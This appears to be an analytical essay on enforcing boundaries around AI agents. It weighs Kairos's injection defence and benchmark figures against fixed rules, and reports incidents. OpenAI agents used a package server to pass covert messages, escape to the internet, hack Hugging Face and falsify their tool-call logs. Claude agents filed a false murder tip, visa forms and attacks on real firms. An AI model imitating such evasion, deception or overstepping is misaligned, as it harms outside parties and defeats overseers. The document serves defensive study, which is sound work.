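Kairos can't trace a value through a language model, so it infers where the value came from by comparing text. It records values that enter from trusted sources, and treats a value in an outgoing effect as trusted if it matches one of them, ignoring capitalisation and spaces. For sensitive data, it checks whether any piece of what the agent read from a sensitive source appears anywhere in the effect. If Kairos misses a match for a trusted address, it defers a harmless effect. Missing a match for a secret is worse, because Kairos may then release the secret.

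Authorization therefore relies on the strong assumption that a manipulated agent doesn't disguise values. The encoded credentials in Anthropic's phishing exercise, for instance, would not match the originals. But Kairos always defers requests to destinations the policy doesn't name, so the judge would still have to approve the theft. Matching can also fail without encoding. Kairos treats an attacker's value as trusted if it is identical to a trusted one, and a sensitive file loses its label if the agent copies it to a new location before reading it.

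The judge is a second language model with no tools. It receives the user's task, the policy, the held effects, the events that led to them and the relevant untrusted text. Kairos describes the origin of each value in words, such as the name of a file, because a language model tends to read the label "untrusted" as a verdict. An attacker could use the untrusted text to persuade the judge, but the judge can't overturn a refusal by a fixed rule, and Kairos treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. Kairos would be a simple monitor if the judge refused everything.

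### Results on three tests

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and on two benchmarks that build on it. One is AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed. The other is from *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model rewrites injections until they get past a defence. GPT-4.1 was the judge in all the runs below.

| Test | Agent | Attack success, undefended → Kairos | Benign utility, undefended → Kairos |
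|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% → 1.3% | 87.0% → 84.6% |
| AgentDojo | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% → 2.4% | 29.8% → 32.3% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% |

These tests measure authorization, not confinement, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in software and there was no virtual machine boundary to test. An adapter passed each tool call to Kairos as an event. Each configuration ran only once, so the small differences in benign utility could be due to chance. The undefended figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from those benchmarks' own publications. The policies contained no rules that refuse actions outright, because such rules would have reflected the researchers' knowledge of the attacks.

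The results for each setting imply that about 14 of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against Kairos with GPT-4.1, 11 of them in the travel agency and three in Slack. Kairos compared well with the other defences in the same set-up. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. Progent, in which a language model writes limits on tool calls for each task, completed 78.2% but let 11.5% of attacks through.

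Holding effects reduced utility more on AgentDyn's longer tasks. When attacks were present, Kairos completed 37.1% of user tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those with two or more kept only 62%, because later steps often depended on effects that were still held.

AutoDojo is the hardest test of the judge. Its attacker learns only whether each injection succeeded, and in this experiment it had six rounds to rewrite its injections. Ma and colleagues found that one injection detector stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. The attacks that beat Kairos targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An attacker who knew the policy and could practise against the judge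 would probably succeed more often than the 8.8% measured here. Progent did about as well as Kairos on AutoDojo, with 7.7% attack success and 63.2% benign utility.

The agents in these tests are fairly old, and newer ones resist injections much better on their own. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 leading models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The tests differ too much to compare these figures with the 47.0%. But a monitor on a newer agent has fewer injections to stop, and a strict one would probably still block about as much ordinary work.

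Checks at the boundary take a couple of milliseconds each, so most of the overhead comes from the judge, which increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% under attack. CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent.

The judge doesn't seem to need a very large model. Hempel and colleagues paired three sizes of agent with three sizes of judge on the banking tasks, and attack success never exceeded 2.1%. With the smallest judge, two of the agents each completed two fewer ordinary banking tasks, but there are only 16 of those tasks.

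### The cost of removing the judge

In the strict version, Hempel and colleagues kept the agent, tasks and policy the same but refused every effect that Kairos would have deferred. Benign utility fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, and completion under attack fell from 69.5% to 34.7%. Attack success stayed within what they considered normal variation between runs.

This is direct evidence about simple monitoring because the fixed rules were identical in both versions. Comparing CaMeL with an undefended agent, by contrast, mixes the loss from the rules with the loss from planning in advance. The loss in Kairos is about as large as the one Garby and colleagues found when they switched on CaMeL's rules for banking tasks, but it occurs across all four AgentDojo settings and with an agent that can plan as it goes.

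The strict version lost half the tasks even though the policy approved 83% of effects in ordinary runs. The other 17% were nearly all legitimate, and the judge approved all but one. A task usually fails if the monitor refuses any step it needs. Li and colleagues put the average AgentDojo task at 3.49 steps. If each step had an independent 17% chance of refusal, about 52% of tasks that long would avoid one, close to the observed half. The match is partly luck, because refusals probably concentrate on consequential steps such as payments. On the same assumption, only about 27% of tasks would avoid a refusal at AgentDyn's average length of 7.1 steps.

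A gap of 42 points is much too large to be chance, but the finding that the judge did not weaken security is less certain. With the judge, only about 14 attacks succeeded, so the strict version had little room to do better. The attacks were also ones that fixed rules handle well, since an injected recipient or web address usually fails the provenance test. None of them combined steps that were legitimate on their own into something harmful. An agent that disguised values on purpose might expose differences that these tests couldn't detect.

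The experiment also doesn't show how well a judge would do if it had to decide immediately, because it removed both the judge and the ability to hold effects.

The loss could be smaller in a real deployment, because the tests had no human to approve blocked actions and a company could add its suppliers and contacts to the trusted sources. It could also be larger, because a real boundary carries file operations and network requests instead of named tool calls. A policy can express fewer rules about these, so more effects would need the judge's decision, and a strict monitor would refuse them.

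### Rules written for the task

How much fixed rules reduce the number of tasks an agent completes depends heavily on the rules. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on AgentDojo with the same monitor and the same agent, GPT-4o. The first blocked any consequential action once the agent had untrusted text in its context. The second evaluated each action separately, including whether the user had asked for it and where its target came from. The agent completed 32–33% of ordinary tasks under the first policy and 57–63% under the second, compared with 79–84% under neither. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded under either policy.

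Looser rules reduce task completion less. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a monitor that mainly restricts kinds of action and combinations of them, such as reading a confidential file and then sending a message outside. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, task completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. The simulated human's approval therefore recovered only about five points, compared with 42 for the judge in Kairos. But the looser rules also stopped less. When Muruaga inserted attackers' tool calls directly, none of the attempts to send data out succeeded, but 12.1% of the attempts to manipulate records such as calendar entries did.

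Rules that suit one set of tasks can fail badly on another. *ActGov* (2026) tested rules that a language model had refined through practice on example tasks and attacks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, agents completed 76.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 60.0% under rules refined on similar tasks, and only 10.0% under rules refined on another benchmark, AgentDojo.

This suggests writing new rules for every task, which *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does with a language model. The model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so an attacker's text can't influence the rules it writes at the start. If the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rules can require it to list recent transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list. A fixed program checks each tool call against the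 rules in under a millisecond.

Across four models, agents with these rules completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without them. Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The rules blocked 93–95% of attacks. Some of the policies also include yes-or-no checks by a language model. These checks only add restrictions, so they don't explain the high completion rate, and the security analysis assumed that attackers could fool all of them.

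Strict enforcement can therefore have very little downside when the rules fit the task. But a trained model now writes those rules, usually with nobody reviewing them, and takes 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task. It also makes mistakes. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". When a user delegates part of a task to a document, such as a to-do list, the model writes the rules for that part after the agent has fetched the document, which gives an attacker a chance to influence those rules.

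On a second benchmark, with longer tasks and attacks that use the same tools as the task, the rules eliminated only 64.6% of attacks in the full set. On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as the content of a message or file. In AgentDojo, 36% of the remaining attacks had the same goal, which was only to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer. This involves no tool call for a monitor to check.

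## OpenAI's package server: activity that was visible but not stopped

Kairos protects its user only if the agent has no unmonitored channel to the outside and the software guarding the monitored channels works. Both conditions failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Agents in its research sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They used the server to leave each other messages. They also exploited flaws in it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this activity three times before the break-in.

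Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers examined part of the evidence.

### Ten weeks from the first message to disclosure

OpenAI trains and tests its models on tasks that often need extra software. To avoid connecting each sandbox to public registries, it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package manager. Agents requested packages from this server, which fetched any it didn't already have from outside. Some tasks also let agents use a service that fetched web pages under central controls.

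| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it | No known response |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the server | Around this time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents gained administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
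| July 4–7 | Heavy activity crashed the server | OpenAI found the administrator access, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | No known response |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
| July 19 | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
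| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly |

The July rebuild fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI also removed a password that many sandboxes shared and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. The rebuild happened to erase the message board too. But the new server still connected all the agents to one another and to the internet. Less than 47 hours after it came online, an agent used it to open an outside web page.

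At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI didn't yet know it was responsible. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

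### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual filters against hacking.

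The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the codes without breaking in. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained that way. Most attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, and a smaller number were mainly looking for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its code, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

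No outsider had planted instructions to start the activity, so defences against prompt injection would have had nothing to detect at first, although agents later took orders from strangers on the message board. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few declined, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

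The figures for agents and messages are probably reliable, because they come from the server's records and from transcripts that cover most of the activity. The findings about motives are less certain, because Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. OpenAI also set the dates, agreed the list of questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* shouldn't be called independent because it was produced on these terms.

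Some agents learned to falsify the record of their own tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always as a small test. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but this is hard to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the researchers. Either way, a monitor that relies on records made inside the sandbox could be deceived like this, which is a reason to record effects at a point the agent can't reach.

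### The package server as part of the boundary

Under Lampson's 1973 rule, anything a confined program calls must itself be trusted or confined. OpenAI's server wasn't confined, because it could connect to the internet, and it didn't deserve trust, because it was a large commercial product with flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

The server had in effect become the monitor for outgoing traffic. It decided which requests to pass on, so anyone who controlled it could decide what crossed the boundary. It clearly failed two of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, because the agents tampered with it and it was much too complex to verify completely. A package manager has to understand many package formats, keep copies, manage accounts and run extensions, and an attacker can look for mistakes in each.

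*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation, since OpenAI separated the agents from one another but let all of them reach the same networked component. That seems to describe the design accurately. The agents' ability still mattered, because they had to find several unknown flaws to exploit the component, and few ordinary programs in a sandbox would have done so.

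OpenAI's outbound network controls, the simpler part of the boundary, worked better than the package server. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. The controls blocked that attempt, and the agent then went through the package server, which they allowed it to reach. A fixed rule therefore stopped a capable attacker from connecting directly, even after the attacker had escaped its sandbox, but didn't cover what the server would do on the attacker's behalf.

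The web-fetching service had a similar weakness. In late May, agents used it, along with passwords that other people had accidentally exposed online, to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. A rule allowing only requests that fetch information, like the optional one in Codex, would probably have stopped the agents from creating the repository.

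### Rules on writes, volume and destinations

OpenAI doesn't report testing which simple rules would have caught the activity, so the following is inference from the published details.

Installing a package mostly involves reading from the server, so an obvious safeguard is to forbid agents from writing to it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *What Happened* that the agents should never have had write access. A ban on writing would have blocked the first notes, which were ordinary files, but it would have been less effective after the rebuild, when agents put their messages in folder names. Wijk and colleagues found that this took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Some agents didn't need to create a folder. They requested pages with invented names, and the server stored the names where other agents could read them.

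This is the leak through shared storage that Lampson described. To close it, an operator would have to hide each agent's requests from the others, for example by giving every sandbox its own temporary cache. Agents could still install packages, but the server would download and store many of them repeatedly, and avoiding that repetition is one of the main reasons to run such a server.

Volume is easier to measure, but early on it gave little sign of the activity. The note of May 12 was a single short file. In the first three hours of the main July message board, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about seven per agent per hour. Installing one ordinary project can require more requests than that. By July 20, two weeks after the rebuild, the part of the server that held the main board contained about 20 million files and folders. A limit based on normal use would presumably have been exceeded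 well before then. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once, so a limit low enough to catch the first conversations might also have interrupted many legitimate installations.

The content of the requests was more revealing than their number. Wijk and colleagues' first look at the entries that weren't messages suggested that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the server. A rule that accepted only correctly formed requests for known packages might therefore have refused most of the traffic with little disruption to real installations. The rule would mainly hinder agents that need something unusual. Security testing, for example, often requires an old version of an obscure library. Someone would have to add each such package to the list of known packages or install it in advance, as the cloud version of Codex does before its agent starts.

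A rule about which sites the server may contact looks the most promising. After the rebuild, the first outside page an agent reached was a public bug tracker, and agents later sent requests to a screenshot service and a website for testing web requests. A server meant only to fetch packages has no reason to contact any of these. An allowlist of package registries would have blocked these requests without affecting installations from those registries.

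That allowlist would have to be in a separate firewall that the server can't reconfigure, because agents gained administrator access to the server three times. It would also have to exclude, or treat separately, sites that host packages but also let anyone with an account upload material. OpenAI's agents apparently needed at least one such site, GitHub, since the main message board was in a cache for GitHub files. No rule about outside destinations would have affected the message board, because the messages never had to leave OpenAI's network.

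### Three warnings before the break-in

By the end of May, an internal OpenAI team had observed both the message board and the forbidden internet access, which was enough to act on. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, says the team did nothing about it. OpenAI doesn't describe what the team did, but says some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

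The delay affected the model's training. According to Willison's timeline, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training its new, highly persistent model on June 11, with access to the same server and the messages on it. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded, and so reinforced, improvised communication between agents. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran a model that had trained while the first board existed.

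The June 27 alert is the hardest to attribute to poor visibility. A security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The staff may have regarded network scanning as normal behaviour in a hacking test.

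A week later, the server crashed, and this time OpenAI took it offline. The people leading this response did not know about the message board, even though other staff had identified it twice. They treated the incident as a compromised server, repaired the server and approved more tests. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports the same pattern of missed warnings and failures to act.

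OpenAI's explanation is that the activity didn't fit its existing categories, which assigned agents that cheat on tasks to researchers working on model behaviour and compromised servers to security staff. This is plausible, because cheating by models in training is common and OpenAI usually deals with it by fixing the task. It would also explain why the outage prompted more action than the earlier observations had, since any operations team recognises an outage as a problem, whether or not an AI model caused it.

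A better monitor alone would not have fixed this. If a destination rule had only raised an alert on June 27, the same staff might have given the same advice. A rule that blocked the request would have helped even if nobody read the alert, although agents could have kept looking for another route until the run ended.

The last alert shows how quickly responders have to act. The security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, used a publicly known operating system flaw to escape from a container to its host machine, and gained administrator access to the cluster. The alert was correct, but much of the damage inside OpenAI happened while people were investigating it.

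### More isolation and more monitoring of reasoning

OpenAI first cut off nearly everything. On July 20 it denied all outbound network access from the research sandboxes and blocked the package server, which it later removed from that environment completely. It then began rebuilding with several changes:

- Untrusted code from models runs in virtual machines, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another at the surrounding cluster.
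- High-risk tasks can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a cached web service that some tasks need.
- Independent firewalls enforce the limits, and compromised services should not be able to change them.
- Monitoring of approved connections includes checks for unusual volumes of data.

These are mostly fixed rules, and they address the main gap by treating supporting services as part of the boundary. OpenAI describes the resulting cost and delay as significant but gives no figures, so the cost of losing the package server can't be separated from that of the other work. It paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

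OpenAI is also devoting more computing power to learned monitors that read a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

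That estimate is believable, since the agents often wrote openly about attacking an outside company. It is probably also optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using examples from this incident, and a future incident may look different. Fixed rules would have had a timing advantage. A firewall could have blocked the package server's first request to the bug tracker on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas a reasoning monitor only raises an alert unless someone connects it to a control that stops the run.

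OpenAI has therefore added a fixed rule. Its staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would have called for a pause, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a run if nobody responds.

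Applying the rule may be difficult when thousands of agents run at once. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that an employee handling alerts would mostly read summaries written by other models, which might describe the agents too favourably. The commenter added that coordination between agents might not be visible in any single transcript. Wijk and colleagues encountered the first problem when GPT-5.6 Sol failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious.

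In September, OpenAI discovered another unintended path. Green reports that an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a remote chatbot, and that OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning runs of its latest internal model after catching it. OpenAI announced the pause about four weeks after describing its new controls. DNS is like the package server in that many programs need it and it passes requests on to outside machines. The ping attack leaked secret keys by the same general route. A fixed rule can close this route by allowing lookups only for approved names. A sandbox that needs only packages could do without outside lookups, because the package server can make them itself.

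## Claude on live websites: permitted actions with harmful meaning

A rule about destinations suits a package server but is much harder to write for an agent whose task is to use the web. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open murder cases. Claude submitted a false tip through the page's form.

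### A false tip and 20 visa applications

*Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic had found the tip in a review of transcripts, but press accounts don't say when.

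The police then found the tip in the site's records, already marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, they said technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). The outcome depended on a spam check that Anthropic didn't control. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

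Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, sorts Claude's actions into four categories: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data that required a token or a payment, and getting around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It left out the organisations' names and many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

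The other forms included 20 applications for US visas. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude submitted one in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website, and that the department had processed none of them when Anthropic found them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete and that the agents sent them after their practice environments failed to load. The White House responded by telling AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents.

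Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The visa applications fit that description, but the police tip doesn't seem to. Claude was told to perform a task on the page, which was a form, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it met any restriction.

### One request with two meanings

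A monitor at the edge of the network could have recorded the whole submission: a web address, a request that sends data, and the text in each field. If Claude next visited a site where developers practise filling in forms, it would send the same type of request, perhaps with the same fields, such as a name, a phone number and a message. The practice site throws the message away, while the police may treat it as evidence. A rule about request types can't detect that difference because it lies in what the recipient does with the message.

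A site's address is sometimes a useful clue. A rule against submitting anything to .gov addresses would presumably have stopped the visa applications, but not the tip, because the police site's address ends in .com. Anthropic could prohibit that address too, but hospitals, insurers, schools and crisis lines also take forms whose contents matter, and nobody has a complete list of such sites.

Even with a perfect list, a harder problem would remain, because a fixed rule can't distinguish Claude's tip from the same tip sent for a real witness. If the witness asked an assistant to send the police the same words through the same form, the two requests could be identical, but the witness's would be a good use of an assistant. The rule would have to allow both or block both. Telling them apart requires knowing whether anyone saw what the tip describes, and network traffic doesn't show that. The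 privacy rule for the email assistant was easier in this respect because the email contained the personal data.

A learned monitor could read the page and compare the form with the agent's task. It would probably catch many cases like this one, since a site about unsolved murders is an obvious warning. However, Claude had the same page and sent the tip anyway, so having the relevant information doesn't guarantee a good decision.

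A fixed rule could also have used the fact that Claude was taking part in an exercise. Every tip sent from an Anthropic evaluation is false, because real witnesses don't report crimes that way. If the operator is willing to treat every form in the exercise the same way, the monitor doesn't need to distinguish the forms that matter from those that don't.

### Three possible rules for web practice

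Anthropic could have blocked all submissions, allowed only listed sites, or given the agent copies of websites to practise on. The effects in this table are inferences from the published details.

| Rule | Police tip | Visa applications | Work it would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block all submissions | Stopped | Stopped | Sending forms, logging in, some searches |
| Allow only listed sites | Stopped, unless the police site was listed | Stopped, unless the State Department's site was listed | Practice on unfamiliar sites |
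| Use copies and block the real sites | Stopped | Stopped | Tasks that need current information or a real site's responses |

Submissions are hard to block by request type because request types only loosely match the everyday idea of submitting. Browsers send most forms as POST requests, the type that Codex's fetch-only setting blocks. But many websites use POST for searches that change nothing, and some accept forms through GET, which that setting allows. A ban on POST would break some harmless browsing and let some submissions through. It might also have done little to keep an agent from the data that required a token or a payment, because fetching is often enough to obtain data.

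How much the ban limits an exercise depends on what the exercise is for. Fortune mentions a government form, probably the visa application, that the model should have completed without submitting. The ban would have enforced that instruction and barely limited the exercise, since a tester can grade a completed form before anyone sends it. But a test of whether an agent can book a restaurant table needs the final step, because the restaurant may reject the booking.

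An allowlist would have ended the random selection of pages. Anthropic presumably chose pages at random so that the model would encounter sites nobody had picked, and an agent that has practised on only a few hundred approved sites may do worse on others. As with Cowork's allowlist, an entry could also allow more than intended, since a city website listed for its swimming pool opening hours may also accept crime reports. The network would have to enforce the list, because Claude got around limits in its fetching tool.

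A compromise would be to let the agent read any site but submit forms only to listed ones. This would have stopped the tip. The agent could still explore unlisted sites and fill in their forms, and would lose only practice at submitting them.

On a copy of a website, the agent can also practise the final step, submitting the form. The data goes to a server that the tester controls, so the tester can check every field and a false statement reaches nobody outside the test. AgentDojo's simulated bank works similarly. But copies take work to build and keep up to date, and a copied page doesn't include the software behind the original. A real form may reject a date, send a code to a phone or time out halfway through, and an agent that has never met these obstacles is poorly prepared for the real site.

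The visa applications also show that copies of a website are not enough by themselves. The agents had practice environments but used the real website when those failed to load. A tester therefore needs both a working copy and a network rule that blocks the real site. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) advises outside testers to confirm that each hacking exercise is solvable, because agents often look for another way to finish when their target is offline.

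### Earlier cases in which the boundary was missing

Earlier in the year, Claude had done more serious damage that a much simpler rule would have prevented. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

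The models were doing hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious incident, the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

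A monitor could have stopped these attacks without understanding them, because the exercises required no connection except the one to the model and a firewall could have blocked all others. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the only limit in place was a false statement in the prompt. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that could be wrong.

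The evidence was also available long before anyone looked for it. The earliest of the three original incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't start its review until July 23. It had identified all three by the next day. It had generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. That practice may also help explain why the police tip went unnoticed for so long.

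Anthropic's later tests of its monitors show how a learned monitor can misread activity it observes in full. In one of the three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run treated this as true and missed the incident, although it caught the other two. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch such behaviour reliably. A firewall would have blocked the upload regardless of what the model had written.

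The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. An earlier summary, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026), says the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The two accounts give different impressions, but they could both be true if the effects were minor.

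A destination rule might have helped in the institute's tests, because the target was inside the simulated network. The institute could have allowed connections only to that network and a few reference sites. The tests would have lost some of the realism that the institute presumably wanted from internet access. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

Fixed rules can therefore handle the hacking exercises much more easily than the police tip. In Irregular's exercises, any internet connection was a mistake, and the fault was the lack of a block. In the web exercise, Anthropic intended Claude to visit unfamiliar sites and use what it found there. The tip was recorded in the transcript and looked like the kind of action the exercise called for, so the failure was one of judgement.

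### Live internet access suspended

After the July disclosure, Anthropic made it a rule to run hacking evaluations offline by default. It also built a learned monitor that blocks an action when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. Neither measure suits practice on live websites, where the model is supposed to have internet access and has no test environment to escape.

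In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post about The Verge's coverage, says Anthropic doesn't yet trust its security and monitoring to catch such behaviour reliably. This account is second-hand, but it fits the decision, since a company confident in its monitors could have kept the connection and blocked only the bad submissions.

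The suspension rules out any internal test that needs the live web, such as finding a current train fare or completing a form on an unfamiliar site. Some of these tests can use saved pages or copies of sites instead, but the results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave on real websites. This matters because customers can still use Claude on the live web. A customer's agent may have good reason to submit a form, so a monitor there can't treat every submission as a mistake.

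There is no clear sign that Anthropic has restored access. On December 5, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had switched off some live web capabilities and narrowed models' access during evaluations. The report did not mention any access being restored. "Narrowed" is weaker than "suspended", so Anthropic may have restored some access, or the report may have described the October decision loosely.

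## Trading orders and the EU AI Act: legal duties to check and record actions

Anthropic chose to suspend its agents' live internet access and can restore it at any time. By contrast, a federal rule has required American stockbrokers since 2011 to run automated checks on orders before the orders reach an exchange. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to keep logs and that people be able to oversee them, but its articles on logging and oversight don't require a fixed rule that blocks bad actions.

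### Credit, price and size

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar trading system, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

Suppose a customer has a credit limit of $1 million and has already used $900,000 of it. The customer's software sends three orders:

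- It tries to buy 2,000 shares at $60. The order would cost $120,000 and take the total to $1.02 million, so the broker's credit check refuses it.
- It tries to buy 100 shares of the same stock at $600, having misplaced a decimal point. The customer has enough credit, but the price is ten times the market's, so the price check refuses the order.
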